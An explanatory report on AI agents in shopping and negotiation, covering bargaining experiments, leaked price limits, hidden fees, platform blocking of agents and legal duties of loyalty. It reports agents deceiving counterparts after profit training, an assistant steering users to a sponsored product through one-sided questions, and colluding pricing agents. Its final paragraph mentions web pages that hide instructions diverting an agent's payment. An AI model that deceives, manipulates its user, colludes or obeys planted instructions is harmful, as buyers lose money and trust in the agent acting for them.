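Erdogan and colleagues found that AI agents achieved less of the possible gains from trade when they knew everyone's exact limits. They tested this in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, each trading one item. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only who valued the item more and who had lower costs, but 64.1% when they knew the exact limits. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With full information, sellers in all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers in nine of them offered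 less relative to what the item was worth to them. The six combinations of different models that the researchers tried also lost between about 5 and 15 percentage points.

Exact information about both sides' limits was more useful when a deal was hard to find. In negotiations between different models where the seller's minimum was close to the buyer's maximum, all six model pairings did better when both sides knew both limits. If a seller needs at least $59 and a buyer will pay at most $61, agents that open far apart may give up before reaching the $2 range where they could agree.

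This suggests using a mediator that knows both limits and keeps them secret. Erdogan and colleagues tested one in a game where agents exchanged several kinds of goods. A mediator with full information came close to the best possible result by proposing whatever gave the two sides the greatest total gain. A marketplace could offer such a service, but its owner would know the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept. As the Uber example showed, a company in that position may be able to keep more of the gain for itself.

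### Training agents for profit

The agents in these tests were general-purpose models with instructions to bargain. A company that negotiates every day could also train its agent to make more profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way. They used two training methods and rewarded the model only for its share of the gain from a deal, so a failed negotiation earned it nothing.

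Training helped whichever side received it. Suppose again that there is $1 to divide. A trained buyer that knew both limits got the price down by about 45 cents more than an untrained one. A trained seller in the same position raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the method. With the more effective method, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so buyers lost money by trading.

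Honesty fell too, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers on the five-step scale, though nothing in the training rewarded deception. The pattern held for goods in higher price ranges, and also when a second AI model judged the messages.

The trained buyer relied more on false or misleading messages than the trained seller did. When the researchers removed the messages and let the agents exchange only prices, the buyer's advantage almost vanished. The seller closed far fewer deals but still pushed up the price, since its advantage came mainly from aggressive offers. A tool that checked a seller's statements would do little to counter those offers. A firm spending limit would do more, because the buyer's agent could refuse any offer above it.

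Training both sides together moved the price in the seller's favour instead of restoring the balance. The two sides also closed fewer deals, which reduced total gains by up to 14% of what was available. In one version, sellers gained 15 cents for each dollar at stake, while buyers lost 22 cents. If companies on both sides of a market trained their agents this way, their combined gains could be smaller than with untrained agents.

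Larger models might not respond in the same way. Unlike the five models in the earlier test, the small one did not favour the uninformed side even before training, and the researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. But the soft bargaining of today's informed agents is poor protection for buyers if sellers can train their agents out of it, and sellers have far more past negotiations to train on than buyers do.

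### How a buyer's limit gets out

A buyer's agent needs its owner's maximum price to decide which offers to refuse, but it may reveal that price to the seller. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models as agents for people in negotiations such as used-goods sales and disputes over bills and refunds. Each agent was given the worst terms its owner would accept, and the models disclosed this limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

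In one case, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, running on Gemma 4, asked for $165 but said in the same sentence that it needed at least $145. The company offered $145, and the agent accepted. The agent met the customer's minimum, but by revealing it, the agent gave up any chance of a larger credit.

The models agreed to something worse than their owner's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, and 16 of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they broke it. The exception, the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B, rarely revealed the limit but broke it most often. When the owner tightened the limit partway through, 15% of the agreements that followed were worse than the new limit, mostly because the agent had stuck to the old one.

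Liu measured how much an agent loses by revealing its limit, using a script as the other side. Once the script detected the limit, it offered exactly that and nothing better. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret captured 70% of the gain a careful agent could have got. Adding one sentence that stated the limit cut this to zero. When Liu added such a sentence to the messages of two language models, they captured about 30 percentage points less. That figure covers only cases where the negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and where the model had not already revealed the limit itself.

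That is close to the worst case, because the script was designed to exploit a limit perfectly. Liu notes that current AI agents often fail to do so, as the Used Car Salesbots experiment showed. But a company could easily write a similar script. It would only need a model that could recognise a limit in a sentence and pass the number to an ordinary program, which would do the bargaining.

A buyer's agent can reveal its spending limit without stating it. Suppose it can spend up to $100 and begins by offering $60. Each time the seller refuses, it closes a quarter of the gap between its offer and its limit, so it offers $70 and then $77.50. The second increase, $7.50, is three quarters of the first, $10. If that pattern continued, the offers would approach $100, so the seller can work out the limit from three offers. Varying the size of the increases would make this harder.

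*When Agents Shop for You* warns that ordinary conversation can also reveal the buyer's limit. An agent looking for a hotel might mention an anniversary, a fixed date and a preference for good restaurants. These details help the hotel find a suitable room, but they also suggest the guest would pay more. The problem is hard to avoid because an agent that says nothing about its owner can't get a good match. The agents in Project Swap did badly mainly because they knew too little about people's tastes.

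Withholding a price limit from the agent is safer than telling the agent to keep it secret. A buyer who would pay $1,000 for a sofa could authorise the agent to spend $700 and have it ask before going higher. The agent can't reveal the $1,000 limit because it doesn't know it. Delegating becomes less convenient, though, because the buyer has to answer the agent's question, and the agent may miss an offer that expires while it waits. A filter that stops messages from stating the limit would also help. Liu found that reminding a model of its duties did not significantly improve its overall performance, and that a program which blocked unauthorised agreements did not affect the disclosures.

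These tests are better evidence about cheap agents than about the best ones. Liu used models with up to 120 billion parameters, mostly with their reasoning switched off, and did not test the leading companies' models. Among the models tested, larger ones were not reliably better at keeping secrets. The best model revealed its owner's limit in 2% of negotiations, so software of this kind can do the task.

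### Who gets the better agent

Buyers often haggle with people who do it for a living. If both sides used the same model, much of that difference in skill should disappear, and the results from Project Deal suggest that the price would be close to what two equally weak agents would agree on. Someone buying their first car would be considerably better off negotiating as well as the dealer, though the dealer would still know more about the car.

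Unequal access could make things worse. If free assistants run on smaller models than those that businesses pay for, buyers will tend to be in the position of the Haiku users, and businesses will find it easier to see what the better model is worth. A shop can run both models side by side and compare its takings, but a household that overpays by $2.45 has nothing to compare the price with. The household may be satisfied with the deal and see no reason to pay for a better assistant.

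People without any agent might do even worse, but some evidence suggests they can benefit when others use one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played bargaining games in small groups and could use AI as an adviser, as a coach that commented on their own ideas, or as a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser but earned the most with the delegate. In groups with access to a delegate, even people who chose not to use it benefited, because they received better offers from those who did.

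An AI agent can benefit people other than its own user by finding trades that nobody had thought of. Two people may each have something the other values more, and an agent that proposes the exchange makes both better off. Project Deal offers some support for this. People whose agents ran on Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents, and each deal also needed the agreement of the other party's agent. But once only the price is left to settle, a better agent can gain more for one side only at the other's expense.

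## Whether buyers' gains survive the sellers' response

The first shoppers to get a better tool face sellers who set their prices before it existed. Once millions of people have it, sellers will change their prices, fees and products, and buyers may keep only part of their initial savings. Something similar happened when the internet made prices easier to compare.

### What happened when shoppers went online

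Some of the best evidence that prices fell comes from life insurance. Around 1996, several websites began showing quotes from many insurers for term life policies, which pay out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. Brown and Goolsbee (2000), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, combined data on policies sold between 1992 and 1997 with a survey of internet use by age, state, occupation and income. Once the websites existed, prices fell faster for groups that went online faster. Brown and Goolsbee estimate that the internet cut term life prices by 8% to 15%, a gain to buyers of $115 million to $215 million a year. Internet use had no such effect before the websites opened, or on whole life policies, which the websites didn't cover.

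According to Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age*, the average annual premium for $1,000 of one-year cover fell 22%, from $3.20 in 1993 to $2.50 in 1997. The websites probably explain only part of that drop, because other forces were also pushing prices down.

Much of what buyers gained came from insurers. If a customer pays $300 instead of $340 for the same policy, $40 moves from the insurer to the customer and the economy as a whole is no richer. The economy does gain when a lower price leads to a worthwhile purchase that would not otherwise have happened, or when a comparison site saves people time.

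Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso found smaller savings on new cars. *Internet Car Retailing* (2001) reports that customers of Autobytel, an online service that referred buyers to dealers, paid about 2% less, or roughly $450 on an average car. *How the Internet Lowers Prices* (2006) estimated that online information and referrals together lowered prices by 1.5%, which was 22% of the dealer's average gross margin. Looking up the car they bought helped people who disliked haggling but not those who enjoyed it. This supports the hope that software helps weak negotiators most.

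Sellers of computer parts found a way to weaken price competition. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied shops that got their customers through Pricewatch, a website that ranked offers by price. In an early draft, they estimated that a shop that raised its price by 1% would lose about half its sales of the cheapest memory modules. The published estimate is lower but still very large.

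The shops responded with obfuscation, deliberately making prices or terms hard to find or compare. Pricewatch sorted memory modules into narrow categories that did not specify quality or warranty terms. A shop could therefore reach the top of the list with a poor module that earned it almost nothing, then offer a better one to customers who clicked through. Ellison and Ellison found that demand for other products was much less sensitive to price.

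Some of what the shops gained this way was not a loss to buyers. A shop that sells everything at cost can't pay its staff, and Ellison and Ellison found that the markups were high enough for efficient online retailers to survive. But the shops earned those markups partly by offering modules of inefficiently low quality as bait. More generally, sellers as a group gain from making search harder and can use internet technology to do it, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

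Price differences persisted online partly because some shoppers compared prices and others didn't, as in Varian's model. When Brown and Goolsbee simulated a similar model, price differences grew until about a tenth of buyers could compare prices without effort, and then shrank. Price differences rose and fell in the insurance data too. Products that looked identical in Pricewatch's list also differed in quality and terms. An AI assistant that read the specifications and the warranty could have exposed the poor modules, but the shops would then have had reason to look for something the assistant didn't check.

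### Fees that careful buyers avoid

Hidden fees can persist even under strong competition. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in a 2006 paper, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. Here is a version of their argument with invented numbers.

A hotel charges $20 for parking that costs it nothing to provide. Half the guests are careful. They know about the fee and park down the road, which takes $5 worth of effort. The other half are naive and don't think about parking until they arrive, so they pay the fee. The hotel earns an average of $10 per guest from parking, so competition pushes the price of a room to $10 below cost. Naive guests end up paying $10 more than the room costs the hotel. Careful guests pay $10 less than the room costs, or $5 less after counting their effort.

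If a rival offered free parking, charged the full cost of the room and advertised that other hotels hide a fee, it would pay to inform those hotels' customers but would not attract them. A naive guest who learned about the fee would become a careful guest, and careful guests do better at the hotels that charge it.

If AI made everyone careful, nobody would pay $20 to park. Hotels would drop the fee and raise the room price to their cost. Naive guests would save $10 each and careful guests would lose $5. With equal numbers of both, the average gain is $2.50 per guest, which is the value of the effort that half the guests no longer need to make to avoid the fee. The rest of the naive guests' gain comes from careful guests, because hotels make no profit either way.

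The change is less pleasant while only some people have become careful:

| Share of guests who pay the fee | Room price compared with cost | Total paid by naive guests | Total borne by careful guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 below | $10 above cost | $5 below cost |
| 40% | $8 below | $12 above cost | $3 below cost |
| 30% | $6 below | $14 above cost | $1 below cost |
| Under 25% | At cost, with free parking | Cost | Cost |

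As the number of naive guests falls, those who remain pay more, because fewer people subsidise the room price. Once fewer than a quarter of guests pay the hidden fee, careful guests would do better at a hotel that advertises its full price, and the hidden fee disappears.

An assistant that avoided the fee with no effort could prevent that last step. Its users would prefer hotels with a hidden fee as long as anyone else was paying it. If 10% of guests had no assistant, the room price would be $2 below cost. Those guests would pay $18 above cost, including the fee, which would fund the $2 discount for everyone else.

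Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, looked for this effect in a simulated car rental market where language models played the renters, the assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day for cars that cost them $80 a day to supply, and made up the difference with two fees. One was up to $15 for returning the car without refuelling it, and the other was up to $12 for a preselected extra that the renter could cancel online.

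When half the renters got assistants that could cancel the extra, their spending fell by $13.70 a day if the companies couldn't respond, and by $8.70 after they adjusted their prices. The daily rate rose by $4.40, and the companies recovered a little over half of the fee income they had lost.

Renters without assistants fared better than the theory predicts. A simpler simulation, with the renters' measured behaviour but fixed rules in place of the language models, had predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. They paid $0.38 more, with a margin of error from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. The companies had cut their fees, which helped everyone. In another version, the companies kept their fees high and renters without assistants paid $5.60 more. The outcome depended heavily on which AI model set the companies' fees.

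The dollar savings may not carry over to real people. Of the $8.70, $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken taxis for $120. Without an assistant, the simulated renters failed to book on about 15% of days, and most people would presumably fail less often. The simulated renters also read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite research that at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. Even so, on their own they cancelled the extra in time for only 36% of rentals, compared with 97% when an assistant could cancel it for them. An assistant that only gave advice did almost as well, at 93%, because the renters followed its plan. A company could undo most of this gain by accepting cancellations only by telephone, which cut the assisted success rate to 13%.

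### Fewer mistakes but worse offers

Sellers can also profit from the mistakes an AI buyer still makes. In Ning's simulated subscription market, the buyer picked the best offer 84.00% of the time with a calculator and 68.57% of the time with a verified total for each offer. But once the two sellers adapted, consumers gained more with the totals (53.06 units) than with the calculator (32.92 units) in the equilibrium that was worst for consumers.

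The calculator did the sums correctly, but the language model wrote the formulas and sometimes left out a charge. In one case, two plans cost 166.8 and 288, but the model's formulas gave 129 and 162. The software therefore chose a plan that left the buyer 60 units better off, when the other would have left them 121.2 better off.

Mistakes like this can make confusing language profitable. When its rival's offer stayed fixed, a seller facing the calculator buyer earned 17.73 with plain wording and 28.23 with more complicated wording for the same charges. With verified totals, the seller earned the most against that rival by using plain wording and charging its lowest price. The calculator was about 5 units better for consumers when averaged over all the offers the sellers could have made, not just the most profitable ones.

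Most of what consumers gained from verified totals came from sellers. Consumers gained 20.14 units and sellers lost 14.51, for a total gain of 5.64 after rounding. The simulation included no cost for producing and checking the totals. If this cost more than 5.64 units per purchase, the economy as a whole would lose, though buyers could still gain if they didn't pay for it.

The reversal is fragile. When Ning recalculated the sellers' best strategies on different samples of contracts, the difference ranged from 13.32 units in favour of the calculator to 33.77 in favour of the totals. The totals had a clearer advantage, of 10.69 to 42.08 units, when the sellers' strategies were kept fixed and tested on new contracts, but some sellers would then have wanted to change strategy. The buyer ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a better one might make too few mistakes to exploit. Longer reasoning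 alone didn't protect the buyer. On a subset of contracts, it made the best choice 86.93% of the time when it could reason at length, yet consumers still lost 4.25 units in the worst case.

### When good recommendations raise prices

Even an AI that never misjudges a product can weaken competition. In the model by Guo and colleagues, a platform sells two of three products that differ in quality, and AI also shows shoppers the third, which they would not otherwise find. Each seller must charge everyone the same price.

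Prices can rise when an AI assistant shows buyers a cheaper alternative. Suppose a mid-range coffee machine has 100 potential buyers. Half are keen and would pay up to $60, and half are thrifty and would pay up to $45. If the machine costs nothing to make, the seller earns $4,500 by charging $45 and $3,000 by charging $60, so it charges $45. Then an assistant shows the thrifty buyers a basic machine so cheap that they will buy the mid-range one only at $25 or less. Selling to all 100 buyers would now bring in only $2,500, so the seller raises its price to $60 and sells only to the keen ones. The maker of a premium machine can then raise its price too, because its closest rival has become more expensive.

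The assistant can also leave a buyer worse off when prices fall. Guo and colleagues assume that people who compare two products give too much weight to whichever attribute differs more in proportion, price or quality. In this invented example, price stands out in both comparisons, and the buyer counts quality at only half of what it is worth to her:

| Options she compares | Worth to her | Price | Actual gain | Gain as she judges it |
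|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: premium | $100 | $44 | $56 | $6 |
| Without AI: basic | $20 | $6 | $14 | $4 |
| With assistant: premium | $100 | $40 | $60 | $10 |
| With assistant: mid-range | $70 | $22 | $48 | $13 |

Without AI, a buyer chooses the premium machine and gains $56. With an AI assistant, she is correctly shown the two machines that are best for her, and the premium one is $4 cheaper than before. But its price looks high next to the mid-range machine, so she buys the mid-range one instead and gains only $48. Guo and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox".

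An agent would buy the premium machine for her and gain her $60 at those prices. But sellers would then change their prices. A person who counts quality at half its worth will pay at most $40 more for the premium machine than for the basic one, while an agent that counts it fully will pay up to $80 more. Buyers' bias had kept down the price of better products, and delegating to an agent removes that bias. In the model, consumers as a group can lose as a result, even though the agent always picks the best product available.

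The assistant's effect on total consumer surplus depends on which products the platform was already selling. If it sold the premium and basic products, the assistant increases the surplus wherever the model has a stable outcome, but if it sold the premium and mid-range ones, the assistant can reduce it. Delegation can raise or lower consumer surplus in either case. The model assumes that the AI has exact information about how much each buyer values quality, so these price effects would arise even without mistakes about buyers' preferences.

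### What shoppers learn from one another

AI shopping may also change which sellers stay in business, because buyers rely on what earlier customers found. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* models customers who arrive one after another and see the results of earlier checks and purchases. A good caterer may fail the first few customers' checks by bad luck. If its record becomes poor enough, nobody asks it again, so the record never improves.

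Easier checks make this less likely, because people will still try a caterer they have doubts about when asking takes almost no effort. The paper proves that if prices stay the same, easier search never leaves buyers worse off in the long run.

More thorough checks can do harm if later customers see only whether a seller passed. Imagine that good caterers are free on the right date 80% of the time and bad ones 40%, and that either kind has a 50% chance of offering a menu that suits a guest's allergy. Customers used to check only the date in advance and found out about the menu when the food arrived. Now an agent checks both in advance, but the marketplace records only whether the caterer passed both checks. Good caterers pass 40% of the time and bad ones 20%. Bad caterers used to be three times as likely to fail as good ones, and now they are only a third more likely. Customers therefore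 need a longer record to tell them apart, and good caterers collect more failures in the meantime.

Recording the reason for each failure avoids the problem. In a simulation with 15 firms and five checks before each purchase, an average of 13.3 firms were still being considered after 5,000 customers when the marketplace recorded the result of every check, compared with 6.7 when it recorded only pass or fail.

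Thorough checks can also raise prices, even when customers share everything they learn. Fewer caterers pass all of a customer's checks, so those that do have fewer rivals for that customer, much as in Armstrong's example of buyers who know which product suits them. Cheaper checks did not raise prices this way in the case the paper solves, where all the surviving sellers are alike.

### When pricing software meets buying software

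Some sales will fail because the seller's software and the buyer's software estimate a product's value differently. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows how this can happen even if both follow the same rule. Suppose both are instructed to let the buyer keep 20% of the product's value. The seller's software estimates that the product is worth $150 to the buyer and sets the price at $120. The buyer's agent estimates that it is worth $120 and will pay no more than $96, so no sale takes place.

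The two sides disagree about value here, so evidence behind the seller's estimate might help, but proof that the seller's software followed its rule would not. If both sides shared what they knew and revised their estimates to $135, the seller would ask for $108 and the buyer's agent would accept.

Proof of the rule helps when buyers fear that the seller is charging as much as it can. Buyers who can't see how a price was set impose strict limits, and some good deals then fall through. In one of Xie's worked examples, the seller's software exploits its information when it can't prove restraint, and the buyer's agent requires 25% of the value. When the seller can prove restraint, it gains more by restraining itself, and the agent accepts as little as 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof.

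Sellers won't always provide proof that would save buyers the trouble of checking, even when it would be worthwhile, because sellers have to pay for it. They may also provide too much evidence that a buyer values something highly, because it can justify a higher price.

A seller that plans to deal with the same buyer again has another reason for restraint. Xie cites a 2010 field experiment by Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester on customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. A buying agent that recorded every price could detect such discounts more reliably than people do. But it would have to identify the seller, and a marketplace trader can change its name.

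Buyers' AI tools help little if the sellers' software stops competing. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adjusting the instructions given to AI pricing agents can lead them to collude stably. A buyer who compares every shop gains nothing when they all charge the same high price. High prices don't prove collusion, though. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) highlights one simulated case in which sellers passed on only part of a fall in their costs, and concludes that this doesn't establish strategic collusion.

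### Effort that cancels out

Buyers and sellers can both spend more on AI and end up where they started. *Toolflation* (2026) examines competition over wording alone. AI sellers offer software services that AI buyers can use to answer questions. The buyers see no prices or company names, so a seller can win business only through a description of up to 300 characters. The paper reports that the sellers began tailoring their descriptions to the buyers' software without being told to, and that this distorted the market.

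An example with two shops shows the cost of such a contest. The shops share 1,000 sales, each worth $10 in profit, and either shop can spend $2,000 on wording that takes 300 sales from the other.

| | Profit of shop A | Profit of shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither spends | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Only A spends | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Both spend | $3,000 | $3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both shops sell as much as before and waste $4,000 between them. The staff time and computing they use are a real loss, because the contest could only move 300 sales from one shop to the other. If shops need a certain profit to stay open, buyers will eventually pay for part of that loss through higher prices.

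Buyers' agents can waste sellers' effort too, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to cause congestion. If a plumber spends $10 worth of time on each quote and customers ask three plumbers, quoting adds $30 to the cost of an average job. If every customer's agent asks 30 plumbers, it adds $300. Each customer gains a little from one more quote and pays almost nothing to ask for it, so the agents keep asking even when customers as a group would be better off with fewer quotes.

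Plumbers could use their own software to produce quotes, which would make quotes cheap to provide again but less reliable for jobs that someone needs to see in person. They could also charge $10 for a quote. Agents would then ask only when another quote was likely to save their owner more than $10, but customers who used to get three free quotes would pay $30 for them.

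## Who may use their own agent, and whom it must serve

A plumber who is tired of answering AI agents can charge for quotes. An online shop can refuse to serve agents at all, and then an agent's skill at comparing and haggling can't help its user there. It is a legal question whether shops may do this, and whether an agent they do serve must put its user first.

### How shops keep agents out

The mildest method is a text file called robots.txt, in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want, though they can ignore it. Amazon used this method in August 2025 to restrict software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

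A shop can also turn agents away. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser, and a shop can refuse any agent that identifies itself there. If an agent doesn't, the shop has to look for behaviour that seems automated, and can slow down suspected agents with puzzles. Other companies charge for access instead. In 2025, the bank JPMorgan Chase secured payments from firms that collect its customers' account data for other apps.

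Shops give several reasons for blocking agents. An agent that logs in to a customer's account can see private information, and if it orders the wrong pushchair, the shop has to handle the return. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, it said that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

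Platforms also have a more self-interested reason to block shopping agents. The agents bypass the adverts and sponsored listings that bring in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

Suppose a shop earns $3 from an average sale and another $1 from the adverts a person sees while shopping. An agent brings in the $3 but ignores the adverts. If the shop blocks agents, some of their users will come in person and the rest will buy elsewhere. Blocking earns the shop more only if over three quarters come in person. A dominant marketplace might expect that many, but a little-known shop would lose most of them and would earn more by letting agents in. The shops that buyers would find hardest to replace therefore have the most reason to block agents.

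A fee of $1 per sale would replace the lost advertising revenue, though the agent's user would probably pay it in the end. A shop with its own assistant to protect could ask for more. Amazon's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible agent partners, so some of its blocking of agents may be meant to get better terms.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that works much like Google Chrome but has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. On Amazon's site, the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this.

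On October 31, 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity in a letter of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the following Tuesday under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity's Comet agent looked like an ordinary visitor because it sent the same user-agent string as Chrome (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon also complained of risks to customers' data and misuse of Prime membership benefits, Payments Dive reported.

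Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). It argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It also complained of the "pervasive advertising" that Amazon shows shoppers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way, after indicating that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and told the company to destroy the data they had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The injunction never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western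 states, put it on hold within days.

On August 4, the appeals court threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), depends on the meaning of "access", because the hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court treated the assistant as a tool, not a person, and found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed them.

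Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the assistant, which acts far more independently than an ordinary browser. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, whose website let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Power had kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. He also noted that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

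The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but customers had decided to use the assistant. Amazon's expert described only one security risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under the same law if new evidence showed that it had more control over the assistant. It also leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers. On September 10, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

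Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, with a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on the evidence then available about what the servers did. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

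So buyers have won less than the August headlines suggested. Sending Comet to Amazon probably doesn't break the hacking laws, at least in the western states, but the ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve it. If the terms hold up in court, Amazon could also act against its own customers, for instance by closing their accounts, and few people would risk losing years of order history to save a few dollars on a purchase.

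### Why the law overlooked buyers' helpers

Companies had shut out helpful software long before Comet. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter ended the app's free access, and the business closed. He reports that companies also used lawsuits or technical barriers to shut out other tools, including a bargain-hunting shopping assistant.

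Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when Congress passed major laws to protect workers, investors and consumers. Workers and investors also got help from third parties. Unions gained access to workers, and investment advisers came under stricter duties to their clients. For consumers, a 1938 law let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prohibit unfair and deceptive practices, but it did nothing about third parties who help buyers, because hardly any buyers had such help at the time, even to buy a home or take out a loan. Consumer law still deals mainly with buyers and sellers, so a shopping agent has no general right to enter a shop and no special duty to its user.

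He thinks lawmakers should first make sure that helpers can operate, and then that they are loyal. One precedent is a 2018 California law that requires businesses to give consumers their data in a form that other companies' software can read. Another is a federal law that requires credit card companies to investigate disputed charges. The card companies can withhold the shop's money in the meantime.

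The EU and Britain have gone further on access. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, share a customer's data with any company the customer authorises, free and in real time. An agent could use this data to learn what its user buys, but it isn't clear that the Act also lets the agent place orders. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer, because it lets ministers set up schemes, industry by industry, that cover acting on a customer's behalf as well as sharing data.

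### What a loyal agent would owe its user

Access alone could even hurt buyers, if shops had to accept agents that sell their recommendations. For human agents, the law deals with this through a duty of loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the rules that American courts often follow, requires an agent to act loyally for the client's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not take payments from the other side, represent both sides or use the client's secrets for personal gain. A client can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the agent discloses the important facts. An agent who took a secret commission may have to hand it over even if the client lost nothing.

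These rules would cover much of what goes wrong with shopping assistants. An assistant would need the buyer's informed consent to take a commission from a headphone maker, and a line deep in the terms of service might not be enough. Asking one-sided questions to lead a buyer to the sponsored pair, as the assistant in Li's tests did, would be disloyal even though every statement was true. An agent that carelessly revealed the most its user would pay would breach the related duty of care.

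Software can't owe duties itself. The *Restatement* treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the duty would have to fall on a company, most obviously the one that offers the assistant to the public, since it writes the instructions and collects any commission. But a travel site, for example, can't easily correct a bias that a developer trained into the underlying model, so the site might owe the duty to the user and recover its losses from the developer by contract.

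Perplexity's defence complicates this. The company told the court that its assistant has no intent apart from the user's, which suggests that the user should answer for what the assistant does. Another company could make the same argument after its assistant bought the wrong sofa. A firm that doesn't "access" a shop under a hacking law may still be responsible for how it designed the tool, but no court has to accept that distinction until a legislature makes it law.

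Consumer Reports, the American non-profit that tests products, wants AI agents to owe their users loyalty. Its Loyal Agents project with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab is working out what that loyalty should mean in law and how to build and test such agents.

One objection is the cost. In the earlier example, a seller paid the assistant's owner 3 for each sale of the worse product. A loyal owner would give up that payment and have to charge users or find other income, and some people would lose a free service. Lawsuits would add costs that large companies can bear more easily than new ones.

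Another problem is that "loyalty" is vague. It could mean only that payments don't influence recommendations, or it could mean finding the best product in any shop. Under the broad version, companies wouldn't know how long an agent has to search for a $15 kettle. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen, raises a related problem with proposals to make social media companies loyal to their users. It argues that a company that depends on advertising can't put users first without failing its shareholders. The narrow version avoids most of these difficulties but allows an assistant to recommend a product after little searching.

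Disloyalty is also hard to prove when nobody knows exactly what the buyer wanted. If an assistant recommends $120 headphones over an $80 pair, the assistant's owner can say that the buyer seemed to care about comfort. If buyers could prove disloyalty only one time in ten, making the owner return the commission would do little to deter it, just as a small chance of being caught does little to stop sellers from lying.

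A regulator could get around this by running the same large set of requests twice, changing only which seller pays. Say the assistant recommends a pair of headphones in 40% of 2,000 conversations when the maker pays nothing and in 45% of another 2,000 when it pays. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 attempts, so the payment is almost certainly influencing the advice, whatever each buyer wanted. The regulator would need access to the company's system, because an outsider can't switch the payments on and off. The test also wouldn't reveal an assistant that pushes every user to spend more, no matter who pays.

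### Rules written for human readers

Most consumer law is meant to ensure that a person sees certain information before buying. The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and the test in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is how the practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably observant. Neither test fits well when software does the reading. If a shop hides instructions in its web page that divert an agent's payment, no person has read anything misleading. A court might still find the practice unfair, but it would have to extend rules written for human readers.

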